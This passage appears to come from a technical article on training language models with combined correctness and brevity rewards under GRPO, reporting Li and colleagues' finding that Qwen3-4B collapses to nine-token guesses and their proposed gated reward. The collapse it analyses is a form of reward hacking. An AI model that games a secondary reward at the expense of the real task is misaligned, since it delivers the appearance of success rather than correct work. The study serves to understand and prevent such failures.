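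Convergence theorems do not rule out this failure. The guess scores higher on brevity and the full solution scores higher on correctness, so neither beats the other on both. A model that always guesses is therefore Pareto-optimal, and all of its reward gradients are zero. This run would satisfy a theorem guaranteeing that smoothed updates reach a Pareto-stationary point.

With coefficients chosen from exact gradients, the rate of correct answers could not fall below its starting value of 0.41, because the minimum-norm direction never lowers a reward. But once the useless answer has disappeared, any shift between the other two answers raises one reward and lowers the other, so the method stops at whatever mix it has reached. Coefficients of 0.526 for correctness and 0.474 for brevity hold it there. Noise pushes the solver's coefficients towards equality, and with equal coefficients the model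 drifts to the guess.

MARBLE's rule would be subject to the same drift here, because with two rewards its reused steps always apply equal coefficients to separately normalised advantages. The theorem does not cover such advantages, because a correct answer and a brief one can receive different credit in the same group. In Li and colleagues' numerical calculation, however, training with them also ended at the guess for the values in the table. At higher compatibility, the outcome depended on the starting point.

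Real language models collapsed in the same way. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics, with a second reward for answers under 200 tokens:

| Training reward | Problems solved in at least one of four attempts | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 63.4% | 310 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 |
| Separately normalised advantages | 21.7% | 9 |
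| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 175 |

The exact calculation shows that noise is irrelevant in the small example. These runs do not show this by themselves, because they had ordinary sampling noise.

Lowering the weight on brevity fails more because of GRPO than because of the sum. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the exact policy gradient would favour the full solution in the example. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so in a group with no correct answers, scores of 0 and 0.1 give the brief answers the same advantage as scores of 0 and 1 would. Lowering the weight therefore has no effect on hard prompts.

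The last row of the table comes from the remedy that Li and colleagues propose, which changes the reward instead of the gradient estimate. With $R_P$ for the main reward and $R_A$ for the easier one, the training score is

$$R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the easier reward adds. With $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer scores 0, a correct long one 0.5 and a correct short one 1. In the two-reward example, the probability of the full solution then approaches one from any finite starting point, provided $s$ is above zero and $c$ is below one.

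To choose the main reward, they train briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that moves the model least. This test picked correctness in every setting they tried. The method assumes that there is a main reward, and the theorem covers only the case of two yes-or-no rewards. MARBLE combines lettering, composition and three general-purpose scores, with no obvious main reward, and three of its five rewards are continuous.
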